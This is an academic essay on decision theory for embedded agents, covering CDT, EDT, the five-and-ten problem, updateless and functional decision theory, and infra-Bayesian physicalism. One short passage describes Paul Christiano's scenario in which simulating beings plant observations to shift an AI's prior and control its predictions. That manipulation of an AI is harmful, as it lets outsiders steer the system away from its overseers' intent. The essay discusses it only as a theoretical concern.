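All these models still specify which events are the agent's actions. Everitt and colleagues give each action its own node. Joint AIXI and the embedded Bayesian agent predict a transcript in which actions and percepts alternate, so a symbol's position shows whether it is an action, and the data format still separates the agent from its environment. The agent may be very unsure why it acts as it does, but it always knows which symbols record its actions. Meulemans and colleagues point out that a conventional agent would behave identically if it were certain that its environment produced percepts according to the mixture's predictions.

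Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, remove the separation between agent and environment in two stages. They first let the agent share storage with its environment, and then let the environment carry out all of the agent's computations. The environment can also modify the agent. Wyeth and Hutter describe the most extreme version, in which the agent is only a collection of bits on the tape of the machine that computes the world.

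Suppose such an agent has a perfect description of the tape and its update rules, and is considering whether to turn left. To apply CDT, it must set the node for its action, but the description has no such node. It could set the cell that drives a wheel, the cell that stores a calculation's result, or part of the program that does the calculation. Changing the wheel's cell alters one movement, while changing the program could alter every later movement and the behaviour of any copy made afterwards. The update rules determine the effects of each change, but not which change is the agent's choice.

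Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, call CDT underspecified for this reason. An accurate model would show a decision arising from many transistors, and the agent might be spread over several machines. They accept that in practice we could draw a boundary around some part of the model and treat it as a single node, but they worry about what this would leave out. For example, some decisions may take so much computation that the agent overheats, and a model that treats the decision as one indivisible event lacks the details needed to predict this.

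EDT has a related problem, since the bare tape contains no event called "I turn left" to condition on. Someone has to specify which histories of the tape count as ones in which the agent turns left. This can be less exact than CDT's assignment, and could include every history in which at least one stretch of tape carries out this deliberation and ends with "left". The agent wouldn't have to say which stretch it was, or whether two matching stretches were one act or two, but it would still need a rule for recognising its deliberation in a pattern of bits. The transcript models already included the event of turning left, which made EDT seem less dependent on an act bridge than it is. Schwarz's tags could supply an event to condition on, but only if the agent could connect them with the tape.

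As Demski and Garrabrant explain, Orseau and Ring measure an agent's intelligence from the position of a very powerful designer outside the world, who selects an agent to place in it. The bits therefore don't have to solve this problem. The designer's act is clearly defined as writing certain bits in a certain place, and both theories can evaluate it. Once the agent is running, it has no such position. Wyeth and Hutter think the model may capture every problem of embeddedness, but they doubt it is a useful theory of intelligence because it assumes so little. Infra-Bayesian physicalism is a more recent proposal for finding the agent among the programs that the world runs.

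### The five-and-ten problem

Knowing exactly which event is one's act doesn't remove every difficulty. Demski and Garrabrant discuss an agent that can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill and cares only about money. Its output is A(), and the world is a program U() that returns 10 if A() is 10 and 5 if A() is 5. The agent knows both programs. It searches for a proof of a statement of the form

"if A() = 5 then U() = x, and if A() = 10 then U() = y"

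If it finds one in which *x* is greater than *y*, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10. With enough time to search, the agent takes the $5, even though this rule looks safe.

Let P be the statement "if A() = 5 then U() = 5, and if A() = 10 then U() = 0".

1. Suppose P has a proof. The agent finds it, sees that 5 is greater than 0, and takes the $5.
2. The first half of P is then true, because the world returns 5.
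3. The second half is also true, because A() isn't 10, and a conditional with a false antecedent is true in ordinary logic.
4. So if P is provable, P is true. The agent's proof system can establish this much by examining the two programs.
5. By Löb's theorem, a system that can prove "if P is provable, then P" can also prove P.

P is therefore provable, and the agent takes the smaller bill because it has correctly proved that if it takes the larger one it gets nothing. The proof is valid, so more thinking won't expose a mistake. If the agent looks for short proofs first and acts on the first one it finds, it takes the $10 in this simple world. But when the world program is harder to analyse, the misleading proof may be shorter than the straightforward one.

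For an evidential agent that knows its own code, the same difficulty appears as a division by zero. If the agent is certain that it will take the $5, the probability of getting $10 conditional on taking the $10 is 0/0. In this problem at least, the act bridge gives CDT an advantage over EDT. CDT's graph has a node for A() with an arrow to U(), and setting the node to 10 makes U() equal 10, whatever the agent knows about its own behaviour.

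An evidentialist can reply that no real agent is certain what it will do, since its hardware might fail. The conditional probability is then well defined, but it may not be sensible. Soares and Fallenstein imagine an agent that takes the best action only if cosmic rays hit it. Suppose the cosmic rays would also cause damage that costs our agent $8 to repair. Conditional on taking the $10, it expects to end up with $2, so it takes the $5. Its estimate is accurate, because it takes the $10 only when cosmic rays hit it. A causal agent would cut the arrow from the cosmic rays to the action and take the $10. Uncertainty about the situation doesn't help the proof-searching agent either. Demski and Garrabrant note that an agent 95% sure it faces the five-and-ten problem can make the same mistake when it reasons about that case.

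A better remedy is to make the agent take each action now and then, at moments it can't predict. It would soon learn that the $10 bill is worth $10. It would also learn to cooperate with its copy in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, if both players explored at the same moments. If they explored independently, the agent would learn that cooperating against a defector gains it nothing, and would keep defecting.

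An agent can also learn the wrong lesson from exploration when others respond to what it is likely to do. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent applying for a job as a security guard, with an interviewer who can read its source code. An occasional random theft might do the applicant little harm, because the interviewer can't foresee it or may excuse it as an anomaly. But the interviewer would reject an applicant with a policy of stealing. By trying out thefts, the agent learns the consequences of stealing unpredictably, which may be quite different from the consequences of being an agent that steals.

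## Choosing a program's output instead of a physical act

An agent that knows its world only as a tape of bits has no node labelled "my action" to set, and some decision theorists think it should stop looking for one. Oesterheld keeps evidential decision theory but gives the agent a stand-in outside the physical world. Wei Dai, and later Yudkowsky and Soares, have the agent choose a computation's output, wherever that computation runs.

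### A copy that does nothing

Oesterheld suspects that claims of the form "this physical process runs that algorithm" are neither objectively true nor false, since he sees no way to test them. If so, an agent that searches a world model for its own algorithm may have nothing definite to find. In his version of EDT, the agent avoids this search by adding an extra entity to every world model. The entity represents the agent but has no physical effects, and the agent assumes with certainty that it is this entity. Oesterheld calls the entity a logical zombie, a term from the researcher Benja Fallenstein. The agent doesn't have to believe that logical zombies exist, because they are only a device for calculating.

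Since every world contains the inert copy, the agent never has to ask whether it exists in a given world. It conditions on the copy taking an option and works out what this indicates about the physical inhabitants of each world. If two agents at their buttons always do what the copy does, pressing is worth 1 − 50 = −49. The agent therefore doesn't press, and it reaches this answer without deciding which of the two it might be.

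Irrelevant worlds also don't affect how the agent ranks its options, even if it thinks those worlds are very probable. In a world of rocks, the copy's choice is no evidence about anything that happens, so the world adds the same amount to the value of every option. The agent can also respond sensibly to rain, because nobody in a dry world is looking at rain, so the copy's response to rain is no evidence about what people do there.

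CDT can't use this device. Let Z be the copy's choice. Because no arrows lead out of Z, setting it changes nothing else, and

P(e | do(Z = a)) = P(e)

for every option *a*. All options therefore have the same expected utility, and a causal agent that identified with the copy would be indifferent among them. As Oesterheld notes, a causalist could redefine causation so that the copy "logically causes" the choices of its physical counterparts. But somebody would then have to decide which physical agents count as its counterparts.

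The inert copy has a price even for an evidentialist. It makes the agent's observations in every world, so the agent can never rule out a world on the grounds that nobody there has those observations. Consider One Button Per World, where pressing gains 1 in world 1 and loses 50 in world 2. Let *x* and *y* be the amounts by which the copy's pressing raises the probability of a press in each world, if that world is actual. Pressing is worth

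½x − ½ · 50y = x/2 − 25y

or −24.5 if both agents always match the copy. Suppose the inhabitant of world 2 is a machine that reaches the same decisions by a different method, and you are sure it isn't you. An ordinary evidential agent rules out world 2, presses, and gains 1. Oesterheld's agent refuses because of what would happen in a world that, by the ordinary agent's reasoning, can't be actual.

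Oesterheld says that his agent never presses in this problem. That is slightly too strong, because the agent would press if *y* were less than x/50, for instance if the machine's behaviour had nothing to do with the copy's. But as long as the two choices remain correlated, it doesn't matter how clearly the machine is not an instance of the agent.

Oesterheld himself is unsure about the theory. He finds that ignoring the evidence of one's own existence is often counterintuitive. He thinks the best argument for not updating comes from commitments made in advance, but an agent can hardly have made one before it existed. He also suggests a less drastic alternative, keeping ordinary EDT and treating anything that could potentially be you as you.

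### Dai's updateless decision theory

Dai (2009), in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, asks you to imagine being a program S, which receives an input X containing all your memories and sensory data and must return an output. If S returns Y, any program that calls S with the input X will receive Y, and so will any program that instead calls a subroutine logically equivalent to S. The choice also affects a subroutine that returns only the first bit of S's output. Renaming one player's function from Self() to Twin(), which made a causal agent defect against its copy, would therefore not affect Dai's agent, provided it could work out that the two functions always return the same output.

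The physical universe is one more program, or several candidate programs, with S running somewhere inside. For each possible output Y, the agent estimates how likely these programs are to run in various ways. It then chooses the output that maximises

Σ P_Y(E) · U(E)

where each E lists one execution history for every program the agent cares about. Since no agent can foresee all the logical consequences of its output, Dai leaves the probabilities P_Y to an unspecified "mathematical intuition subroutine". Dai also leaves open how to translate preferences about the physical world into preferences about programs. In a later version, which McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, sets out formally, the agent chooses a complete mapping from inputs to outputs before considering any particular input.

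The theory is called updateless because the agent doesn't revise the probabilities of the programs when it receives an input. Dai's example is counterfactual mugging. An agent starts with $100, and someone tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he asks the agent for the $100. If it lands tails, he gives the agent $10,000, but only if he predicts that the agent would have paid after heads. An agent that updates on seeing heads keeps its money, but Dai's agent still counts the run in which the coin lands tails. If the prediction is reliable, paying leaves it with an average of ½ · 0 + ½ · 10,100 = $5,050, compared with $100 for refusing, so it pays.

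Such an agent can still learn. Dai describes an agent that scores points for accurately predicting the colour of each ball drawn from an urn of five red and five white balls. The best policy is to report the proportion of red balls among those left, which is also the answer ordinary updating gives.

Dai pointed out in response to Oesterheld's proposal that updateless decision theory already handled the bridge problem this way. Dai had intended the theory as a variant of EDT in which the "action" is the fact that this source code implements this policy. Dai would keep the evidential version, because it is simpler, until someone shows conclusively that it isn't good enough. Oesterheld agreed that his theory is probably equivalent to the most natural evidential theory of this kind, but he had arrived at it for a different reason. Others had mostly abandoned EDT because of cases like the smoking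 lesion, which he doesn't regard as refuting it.

### Moving the node

Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, keep Pearl's do-operator but apply it to the output of a mathematical function instead of a physical act. A functional decision theory (FDT) agent regards its decision as that output and asks which output would have the best results. If a calculator in Paris and another in Tokyo both add 6288 and 1048, both should show 7336, even if they differ in design. Yudkowsky and Soares say that both displays *subjunctively depend* on the same function. If both calculators are pink, their colours have no such connection, because buying a green one in Paris would not have changed the colour of the one in Tokyo.

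A small graph of Newcomb's problem shows the difference. Let F be the output of the agent's decision function, A its physical act, B the content of the opaque box and Z an inert copy's choice. The arrows are

F → A → payoff

F → B → payoff

F → Z

Suppose A and Z always match F, and the predictor is right 99% of the time. Let *f* be the agent's credence that F is "one box", and let *p* be the resulting probability that the box is full.

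| Operation | Value of one box | Value of both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Set A | 1,000,000p | 1,000,000p + 1,000 |
| Set Z | 11,000 + 979,000f | 11,000 + 979,000f |
| Set F | 990,000 | 11,000 |
| Condition on A, Z or F | 990,000 | 11,000 |

Setting the act A cuts the arrow from the function's output F, so the probability that the box is full stays the same and two-boxing is better by $1,000. Setting F instead changes both the act and the prediction, because F is a common cause of everything the agent's instances do. One-boxing then has the higher expected value, though the calculation is otherwise the same as CDT's.

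But FDT doesn't preserve every correlation. The lesion that causes both smoking and cancer doesn't compute anyone's decision, so Yudkowsky and Soares draw no arrow from F to the lesion, and their agent smokes. FDT also resembles Dai's theory in that the agent doesn't update on its observations. When the agent observes something different, it sets a different node, namely the function's output for that observation.

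Not updating helps in a case from Yudkowsky and Soares about a house that may have termites, which would cost the owner $1,000,000. An honest and accurate predictor sends the owner a letter if and only if exactly one of two things is true: the house has termites, or the owner will respond to the letter by paying $1,000. An ordinary evidential agent who receives the letter pays, because paying would mean there are no termites. But if *t* is the prior probability of termites, the policy of paying costs an extra 1,000(1 − *t*) dollars on average and never prevents an infestation. FDT, Dai's theory and EDT with an inert copy recommend refusing. CDT does too, since paying can't get rid of termites.

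*A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (MacAskill 2019) describes a case where not updating looks much worse. You must take one of two open boxes. The left one contains a bomb that will burn you to death, and the right one is empty but costs $100. A predictor who errs once in 10²⁴ cases put the bomb on the left because she predicted you would take the right. As a policy, taking the left box saves $100 at a 10⁻²⁴ risk of death, which is worthwhile unless you value your life at more than $10²⁶. FDT therefore recommends taking the left box even though you can see the bomb. MacAskill thinks an agent who knows exactly what each option will bring should take the best one. A defender can reply that almost nobody with this policy ever sees a bomb, though this doesn't help the rare person who does.

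### Physical and algorithmic evidence

In the last row of the table, it makes no difference whether the agent conditions on its act, the copy's choice or the function's output. MacDermott and colleagues say that, in general, the choice between a physical and an algorithmic picture of the agent appears irrelevant to evidentialists, because one agent's decision is evidence about the decisions of similar agents, and vice versa. They leave this choice out of their classification of evidential theories.

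However, evidence can run in both directions without being equally strong in each. The agent in the cosmic ray example takes a $5 bill because it believes it would take the $10 only if a ray hit it and caused $8 of damage. Suppose a ray strikes one time in a thousand and reverses the output of the agent's program, and the agent assigns a probability of only one in a million to its program outputting "take the $10".

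If the agent conditions on its hand taking the $10, it becomes 99.9% sure that a ray has struck, and expects to end up with about $2. If it conditions on its *program* outputting "take the $10", the probability of a ray is still one in a thousand, and it expects about $9.99. The physical picture therefore recommends the $5 and the algorithmic picture recommends the $10, although both calculations are evidential. (If the agent were certain of its program's output, the second calculation would be undefined.)

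MacDermott and colleagues mention another possible counterexample to their claim. Dai's theory, which Dai intended to be evidential and algorithmic, seems to disagree with an updateless version of ordinary EDT about the smoking lesion. They prefer to treat it as a theory about logical causation, which preserves their claim but conflicts with Dai's description.

The disagreement about the lesion may depend on how well the agent knows itself. Suppose a parasite makes its hosts pet kittens, but only by changing their source code. An agent that has read its own code already has all the evidence about infection that its choice could provide, so

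P(infected | code, choice) = P(infected | code)

and it can pet the kitten. This is true under either picture, provided the parasite can't affect the behaviour in any other way. An agent that hasn't read its code would learn something from its choice under both pictures. FDT assumes that the function knows its own formula, and Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Analytic Philosophers* lists it as an open problem to do without this assumption. So the claim about evidentialists seems right if the act always matches the algorithm's output and the agent knows the same things about itself under both pictures. It fails when a fault can separate the act from the output.

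### Which processes compute the function?

The graph has an arrow from F to B because the predictor examined the agent's decision function. In a bare physical model, someone has to decide which processes get such an arrow. In the general formula, A_h now contains every process that computes the function, instead of one physical event, and the act bridge is the rule that puts processes into A_h. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that an FDT agent needs this information as an input, just as a CDT agent needs a causal graph. They call working out such dependencies from observation and experiment perhaps the largest open problem for FDT.

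Oesterheld used merge sort and insertion sort to argue that processes with matching outputs may have different experiences, but FDT doesn't require the experiences to match. If differently designed calculators can depend on the same function, so can two machines that sort by different methods.

The physical facts about a machine don't determine which function it computes. Insertion sort can take roughly n² steps to sort a list of *n* items, while merge sort takes roughly n log n. Given a million items and a deadline, a machine running merge sort may return a sorted list while one running insertion sort returns nothing. Whether the two machines compute the same function depends on whether we treat running out of time as part of the output or as a failure to produce one. Comparing outputs only on the input the agent faces now doesn't solve the problem, because a coin toss could match the agent's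 output once by luck.

MacAskill makes a similar point with a calculator from a foreign country, which displays a minus sign exactly when ours doesn't. If its minus sign means what ours does, it computes the negative of each sum. If people there use the sign to mark positive numbers, it computes the same sums as ours in a different notation. MacAskill thinks there are only two physical processes here and no further fact about which algorithm they run. He concludes that it is likewise indeterminate whether a predictor's simulation runs your algorithm. FDT recommends one-boxing on one interpretation and two-boxing on another.

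If this were ordinary uncertainty about whether the arrow from F to B belongs in the graph, an FDT agent could handle it easily. With credence *j* that it does, one-boxing is better by 979,000j − 1,000(1 − j), so the agent should one-box when *j* exceeds 1/980. MacAskill's objection is that there is no fact about whether the arrow belongs in the graph.

A defender of FDT can answer that the predictor's use of her machine settles what its symbols mean. If she fills the box whenever the machine prints a minus sign, then a minus sign means "one box" for her purposes, whatever it means elsewhere. This is a good answer for machines that somebody uses, but it doesn't rule out unintended computations. MacAskill points out that on most accounts of computation, a physical process runs very many algorithms at once. If part of the US economy happened to have the same structure as an FDT agent's decision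 procedure, the agent would have to imagine the economy changing with the agent's choice. A defender can also reply that anyone who thinks minds are computations already needs facts about which processes compute what. That may be true, but the need for such facts could equally be a reason to doubt that minds are computations.

Predictors that don't compute anything like your decision raise a different problem. MacAskill suggests that a predictor might simply know that Scots tend to one-box and the English tend to two-box. On the most natural reading, FDT then recommends two-boxing, just as CDT does in Neal's town of Norwegians and Italians. MacAskill also imagines a lesion-like process that gradually becomes complicated enough to count as a predictor. At some point in the series FDT has to switch from two-boxing to one-boxing, and he finds it implausible that such a small physical change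 could matter. An agent could respond by raising *j* gradually along the series. The recommendation would still switch at some point, as it does under any expected-utility theory when two options are nearly equal in value, but the agent would need a reason for the value of *j* at each step.

### Supposing a different output

Even if everyone agreed on the arrows in the causal graph, an FDT agent would still have to suppose that its function had a different output. If the function returns "one box" for a given input, the claim that it returns "two boxes" is mathematically false. Schwarz points out in *On Functional Decision Theory* that mathematicians suppose falsehoods in proofs by contradiction, but then accept whatever follows. By that standard, if FDT recommended two-boxing, the opaque box would be empty and would also contain a million dollars. The agent's probabilities would also be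 incoherent, since it would remain certain of elementary arithmetic while supposing something that arithmetic refutes.

Yudkowsky and Soares reply that mathematicians reason comfortably about unproved conjectures, although either the conjecture or its negation is impossible. They add that an FDT agent needs to answer only narrow questions, such as how a predictor's forecast would change if the function's output did. Their reply is reasonable as long as the agent doesn't yet know its output. But uncertainty about mathematics most naturally gives an agent conditional probabilities, which an *evidential* theory uses. It doesn't determine which arrows the agent should draw, so the reply seems to support Dai's version more than theirs.

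Schwarz asks why the agent shouldn't instead suppose "I am the kind of agent who chooses A". That supposition isn't a mathematical falsehood, because some possible agents choose A. It also concerns only the agent, whereas supposing that FDT has a different output means supposing that every FDT agent in history would have acted differently in the same problem.

Schwarz's example is a person deciding whether to have children, knowing that it would make them miserable. They would still rather exist than not, and have reason to think that their father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, the person would probably never have been born, so FDT recommends having children. An ordinary evidential agent in this position would take its own existence into account, see that the father's choice is settled, and stay childless. Oesterheld's agent would have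 children, for the same reason that it refuses to press the button in One Button Per World. Schwarz also asks whether supposing a different output for one problem leaves the outputs for other problems fixed. If it doesn't, FDT could recommend an act because of the benefits of a different act in some other situation.

One might defend FDT by saying that CDT needs a similar leap of imagination. Arbital argues that many philosophers take the causal "what would happen if" as given, which makes their version of CDT no more formal than FDT. But it concedes that nobody has a general algorithm for building causal models that include logical facts. It isn't clear that the existing graphs can represent anything more complicated than the same algorithm running in two places.

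### Is there a bridge in the prior?

EDT with an inert copy has no A_h and no arrows leading out of F, but this does not eliminate act bridges completely, because the agent's prior must still connect the copy with some physical processes and not with others. If the prior made the copy's choice independent of the physical world, conditioning on Z would change nothing, and the evidential agent would be as indifferent as the causal one.

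Suppose the machine at button 2 matches the copy only if the two compute the same function. The evidential agent then refuses to press when it assigns a probability above 2% to their computing the same function, the same threshold as when agent 2 might be running your algorithm. That probability is the agent's opinion about which processes compute its function, so the act bridge is now a probability.

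The best evidential answer is that an agent can use the correlation without any opinion about which functions the devices compute. In MacAskill's example of two calculators, if ours shows 7336, the foreign one will show −7336, whether the foreign minus sign marks negative numbers or positive ones. An FDT agent has to decide whether the two devices run the same algorithm before it can draw its graph. An evidential agent needs only the probability of one display given the other, which doesn't depend on how the minus sign is interpreted.

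The agent can also learn such probabilities. Suppose it starts with odds of 1 to 99 that the machine always matches its choice, and otherwise assumes the machine presses or not at random. Each time the machine matches its choice, the odds double. One match raises the probability of a link to just under 2%, and a second raises it to 3.9%, which is enough to make the agent refuse to press.

The critic can best reply by asking *whose* choices the machine matched. Nobody has observed the inert copy make a choice. The agent has memories, and perhaps a written log, of what a certain body did. To use these as a record of the copy's choices, the agent must already assume that the copy chose what this body did. Ordinary EDT has a similar gap. Before the agent can use the log as evidence about today's choice, it needs an act bridge that connects the proposition "I press" with something in the physical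 world, even if nobody has stated that bridge explicitly.

I think EDT needs this connection, as the critic says, but it can be much less exact than CDT's, as the evidentialist says.

In the graph of Newcomb's problem, conditioning on A, Z or F gave the same values because the three always matched. An evidential agent can treat any of several perfectly correlated events as its act without changing its answer, whereas a causal agent gets a different answer for each. The evidential agent's choice of event does matter when the correlation is imperfect, as it was for the agent that feared cosmic rays.

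Experience may also fail to correct a bad connection. Stuart Armstrong's *Anthropic Decision Theory* discusses "self-confirming linkings", beliefs about how agents' decisions are related that are true if the agents believe them. For example, two similar players in a prisoner's dilemma both cooperate if they both believe their choices are linked, and both defect if they both believe their choices are independent. Their moves match either way, so they see nothing that contradicts their belief, but they are better off when both cooperate.

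A prior that favours short programs could supply some of these connections without anyone listing them. Meulemans and colleagues observed that two similar agents take less code to describe than two unrelated ones, and the same should apply to an inert copy and a physical process that behaves like it. The strength of the connection would still depend on the programming language in which the agent measures length, so a designer could strengthen or weaken it by choosing a different language.

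## Infra-Bayesian physicalism: inferring which programs the world runs

An evidential agent that conditions on an inert copy's choice needs a prior that connects the copy with some physical processes but not others. Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel's infra-Bayesian physicalism (2021) is an attempt to calculate such connections. Each of the agent's hypotheses describes the world without marking any part of it as the agent. The agent knows its own source code, and a formula determines whether the described world would run this code, and on what input.

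Kosoy wants to avoid hypotheses that consist of a physics plus a separate bridge. In an interview with Filan (2022), *14 - Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*, she imagined someone throwing a towel over an AI's camera. An agent like AIXI has hypotheses about its own percepts, and an all-black image is a very simple percept. Such an agent can therefore suppose that a constant of physics changes when the image goes black, and this makes its hypothesis only slightly more complex. But in terms of particles, a towel on one particular camera is an extremely complicated event, and it would be absurd to expect physics to depend on it.

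Kosoy also worries about a kind of manipulation that Paul Christiano described. Beings in a universe with simple physics could simulate the AI and write its observations where a short rule would find them. If this made the whole hypothesis 100 bits shorter than the true one, the AI would think it 2¹⁰⁰ times as likely, and the beings could then control what the AI expected next. Hypotheses without separate bridges would give them less of an advantage.

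### Planning for the worst case

An embedded agent's hypotheses may not include the true world, as with joint AIXI. Kosoy's example is a sequence in which the even-numbered bits follow a pattern and the odd-numbered bits behave in a way the agent has no theory of. If the agent treats the odd bits as fair coin tosses and they aren't, it may fail to learn the pattern in the even bits too.

An infra-Bayesian agent uses a set of probability distributions instead of one. In this example, every distribution in the set has the same pattern for the even bits, but together they allow anything for the odd ones. The agent values each option by its expected utility under the distribution that is worst for that option. Suppose a bet pays $10 if a certain bit is 1, and the agent's set contains every probability from 0.3 to 0.7. The bet is then worth $3 to the agent, which would rather have $4 for certain.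 In return for this caution, the agent is guaranteed an expected payoff at least as high as the worst-case figure if the true distribution is in the set.

Knightian uncertainty is ignorance that leaves an event without a definite probability. Kosoy's theory uses it for facts about programs as well as facts about the world.

### The bridge transform

A physicalist hypothesis has three parts:

- Φ is a set of physical states, each of which is a complete history of the world.
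- Γ is the set of possible assignments of outputs to programs. One member of Γ assigns 63 to a program that multiplies 7 by 9, and another assigns it 16.
- Θ is a joint belief about the two, in the form of a set of distributions over pairs (y, x), with y from Γ and x from Φ.

Γ contains false assignments because the agent doesn't know what every program returns. Θ can connect outputs with physical events. For example, if a computer prints a program's result, Θ may allow only pairs in which the printed number equals the program's assigned output. Strictly, the members of Θ are "contributions", which are like distributions except that their probabilities may sum to less than 1. Whenever Θ contains a contribution, it also contains every smaller one.

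The bridge transform adds a third item, α, the set of output assignments that the physical state leaves open. If every assignment in α gives a program the same output, the physical state determines that output, and the program counts as running. If the assignments disagree, the program is not running, or is running only partially.

The transform of Θ, written Br(Θ), contains a contribution θ over triples (y, α, x) if and only if it meets two conditions:

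1. In every triple to which θ gives any weight, y is a member of α.
2. Take any function s from Γ to Γ, replace y by s(y) in every triple, delete the triples where s(y) is not in α, and then ignore α. The result must belong to Θ.

The idea behind the second condition is that if a physical state leaves several outputs open, replacing the actual output with one of the others should give a result the hypothesis also allows.

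Suppose there is one program, which returns 0 or 1, and the agent has no idea which. The world consists of a lamp that is on or off. First, let the lamp be on exactly when the output is 1, so that Θ allows only (0, off) and (1, on), with any probabilities. If the lamp could be off while both outputs remained open, the triple (0, {0, 1}, off) would have some weight. Exchanging 0 for 1 would then give (1, off), which Θ excludes. So α must be {0} when the lamp is off and {1} when it is on, and the world runs the program.

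Now suppose a fair coin controls the lamp, whatever the program returns, and let α be {0, 1} throughout. If the output is 0, the lamp is on half the time. Replacing 0 with 1 gives a distribution in which the output is 1 and the lamp is still on half the time. Θ allows both distributions, so the world need not be running the program.

Some cases fall in between. If the lamp is on with probability 0.2 when the output is 0 and 0.9 when the output is 1, the two distributions overlap by 0.2 for "on" and 0.1 for "off". The probability that the program doesn't run can be at most the sum of these overlaps, 0.3.

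| Lamp | Chance of "on" if output is 0 | Chance of "on" if output is 1 | Lowest probability that the program runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracks the output | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Tracks it unreliably | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Follows a coin | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

This test avoids some of functional decision theory's problems with identifying which devices compute a function. Our calculator and the foreign one with the reversed minus sign both run the same addition, because each display would have been different if the sum had been different. If the agent is certain that merge sort and insertion sort return the same list, a physical state that determines one output also determines the other, so a machine that runs either one counts as running both.

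The test needs Knightian uncertainty about the output. Suppose the agent instead has a single distribution, in which each output has probability 1/2 and the lamp follows its coin. If α were always {0, 1}, exchanging every 1 for a 0 would give output 0 a probability of 1, twice what Θ allows. So α can be {0, 1} with probability at most 1/2, and the program runs with probability at least 1/2 in a world that has nothing to do with it. This probability rises to at least 90% if the agent is 90% sure that the output is 0, and to 1 if the agent is certain of the output. Kosoy accepts this consequence and says that the answer to whether the universe is running 2 + 2 is always yes.

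Which programs a world runs seems to depend on what the agent knows. Kosoy and Appel answer that the agent is part of the world, so once it has learned a fact about a program, its memory physically contains that fact. This answer is reasonable for the agent's own world but less convincing for a hypothetical world that contains a lamp and no agent. Kosoy and Appel also leave open whether there is an objective fact about which programs run.

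### Supposing that one's own code returns something else

Let G be the agent's source code, a program that takes a history of actions and observations and returns an action. Γ covers programs that run G on a particular history, so the transform provides an observation bridge. According to a hypothesis, the agent will see a red room if the physical state of the world depends on what G returns when its input is a red room.

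To evaluate a policy π, the agent keeps only the contributions in which G's outputs agree with π, and finds the worst expected loss among them. The theory works with losses instead of utilities, so the loss of a policy is

max Σ θ(y, α) · L(y, α)

where L is the agent's loss function and the maximum is over the contributions in Br(Θ) that give weight only to triples in which G follows π. The agent chooses the policy with the lowest result. Like Dai's theory, this one is updateless.

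We can restate One Button Per Agent in these terms. The loss may depend only on programs, so let button 1 start a program whose absence costs 1, and let button 2 stop a program whose absence costs 50. Under a hypothesis in which both buttons go down exactly when G returns "press", pressing has a loss of 50 and not pressing has a loss of 1. Under a hypothesis in which only button 1 depends on G, pressing saves 1. If the first hypothesis has weight *w* and the second has 1 − *w*, pressing is worse by

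49w − (1 − w) = 50w − 1

so the agent refuses when *w* exceeds 2%. EDT with an inert copy had the same threshold. The physicalist agent also reaches its verdict without a credence about which room it is in.

The second copy matters here only because it has a button of its own. A world that runs G once on some input and a world that runs it 80 times on that input have the same α, so the theory gives extra copies no weight. Kosoy argues for this by imagining two servers in different rooms, which look like two copies. She then moves them next to each other, and finally replaces them with one computer that calculates every byte twice to guard against errors. She sees no clear point at which two copies become one. On this view, there is no number of instances for thirding to use. A world that contains no copy drops out of the comparison, as the world of rocks did for Oesterheld's agent.

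The agent takes no responsibility for one kind of copy, which has false memories because somebody ran G on a history that never happened. Kosoy told Filan that an agent that tried to choose for such copies could never trust its own memory, and so could never learn. The agent therefore assumes that G follows the policy only on histories that the world has run from the beginning, with the actions that G really returned, and treats anything else G does as outside its control. This restriction seems sensible and is part of the theory's act bridge, but it doesn't come from the bridge transform. Kosoy and Appel added it because learning requires it.

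In Newcomb's problem, suppose the agent's hand and the predictor's box both depend on the output of a program G. A causal agent would set only the hand. A physicalist agent considering one-boxing instead discards every possibility in which G returns "two boxes", and the box is full in all those that remain. This calculation needs no causal graph. Marcus Ogren's 2025 post *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* classes the approach as functional decision theory, and adds that a causal version would be considerably more complicated because it would have to define time or causes.

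In that respect it looks more like conditioning, but an evidential agent divides by the probability of the act and a physicalist agent doesn't. Suppose a hypothesis consisted of a single distribution that gave two-boxing a probability of 1%. The contributions that remained after supposing two-boxing would add up to at most 1%, so the expected loss of two-boxing would be at most a hundredth of what it should be. The agent would favour two-boxing just because it was unlikely to do it. Kosoy therefore requires Knightian uncertainty about the agent's own behaviour, meaning that for every act the hypothesis contains a distribution that makes the act certain. This also prevents the division by zero that the evidential agent ran into in the five-and-ten problem.

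### The monotonicity principle

When a coin controlled the lamp, the hypothesis allowed that the program wasn't running. The 2021 theory also allows that it is running. If we change α from {0, 1} to {0}, exchanging 0 for 1 deletes the triple, and Θ always contains the resulting smaller contribution. This holds in general, because making α smaller at most deletes extra triples. An agent can therefore be certain that a program is running, but never that it isn't.

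Suppose a program S simulates a person in agony, and the agent counts a loss of 100 if S runs. The agent can switch off the only computer running S, at a loss of 1. If it leaves the computer on, it loses 100. If it switches the computer off, the worst case is that S is running somewhere else, and the total loss is 101. So it leaves the computer on.

The agent must behave as though things never get worse when more programs run, which Kosoy and Appel call the monotonicity principle. Kosoy explains it by pointing out that any physical description might leave out finer detail. For all the agent knows, structures smaller than quantum fields encode many suffering people.

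For such an agent, the destruction of everything is always the worst outcome. A selfish agent must regard its own death as the worst outcome and can never object to another copy of itself. If its only possible experiences are of a red room and a green room, it must rank having neither lowest and having both highest, no matter how unpleasant it finds red rooms.

Kosoy herself told Filan that this was the weirdest and most controversial part of the theory. The post *Infra-Bayesianism naturally leads to the monotonicity principle* objects that it strongly contradicts the intuition that creating suffering people is actively bad. The post also argues that infra-Bayesianism leads to the same principle even without physicalism, given some reasonable further assumptions, and that this is a significant flaw in the whole approach.

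Kosoy and Appel considered several replies, including that human beings may not be physicalist agents and that perhaps we should accept the principle. They also suggested that people who seem to prefer death to a terrible life may be giving some credence to an afterlife. That seems strained, and it is hard to see how it would help with S, since someone can want a stranger's agony to stop without having any opinion about an afterlife.

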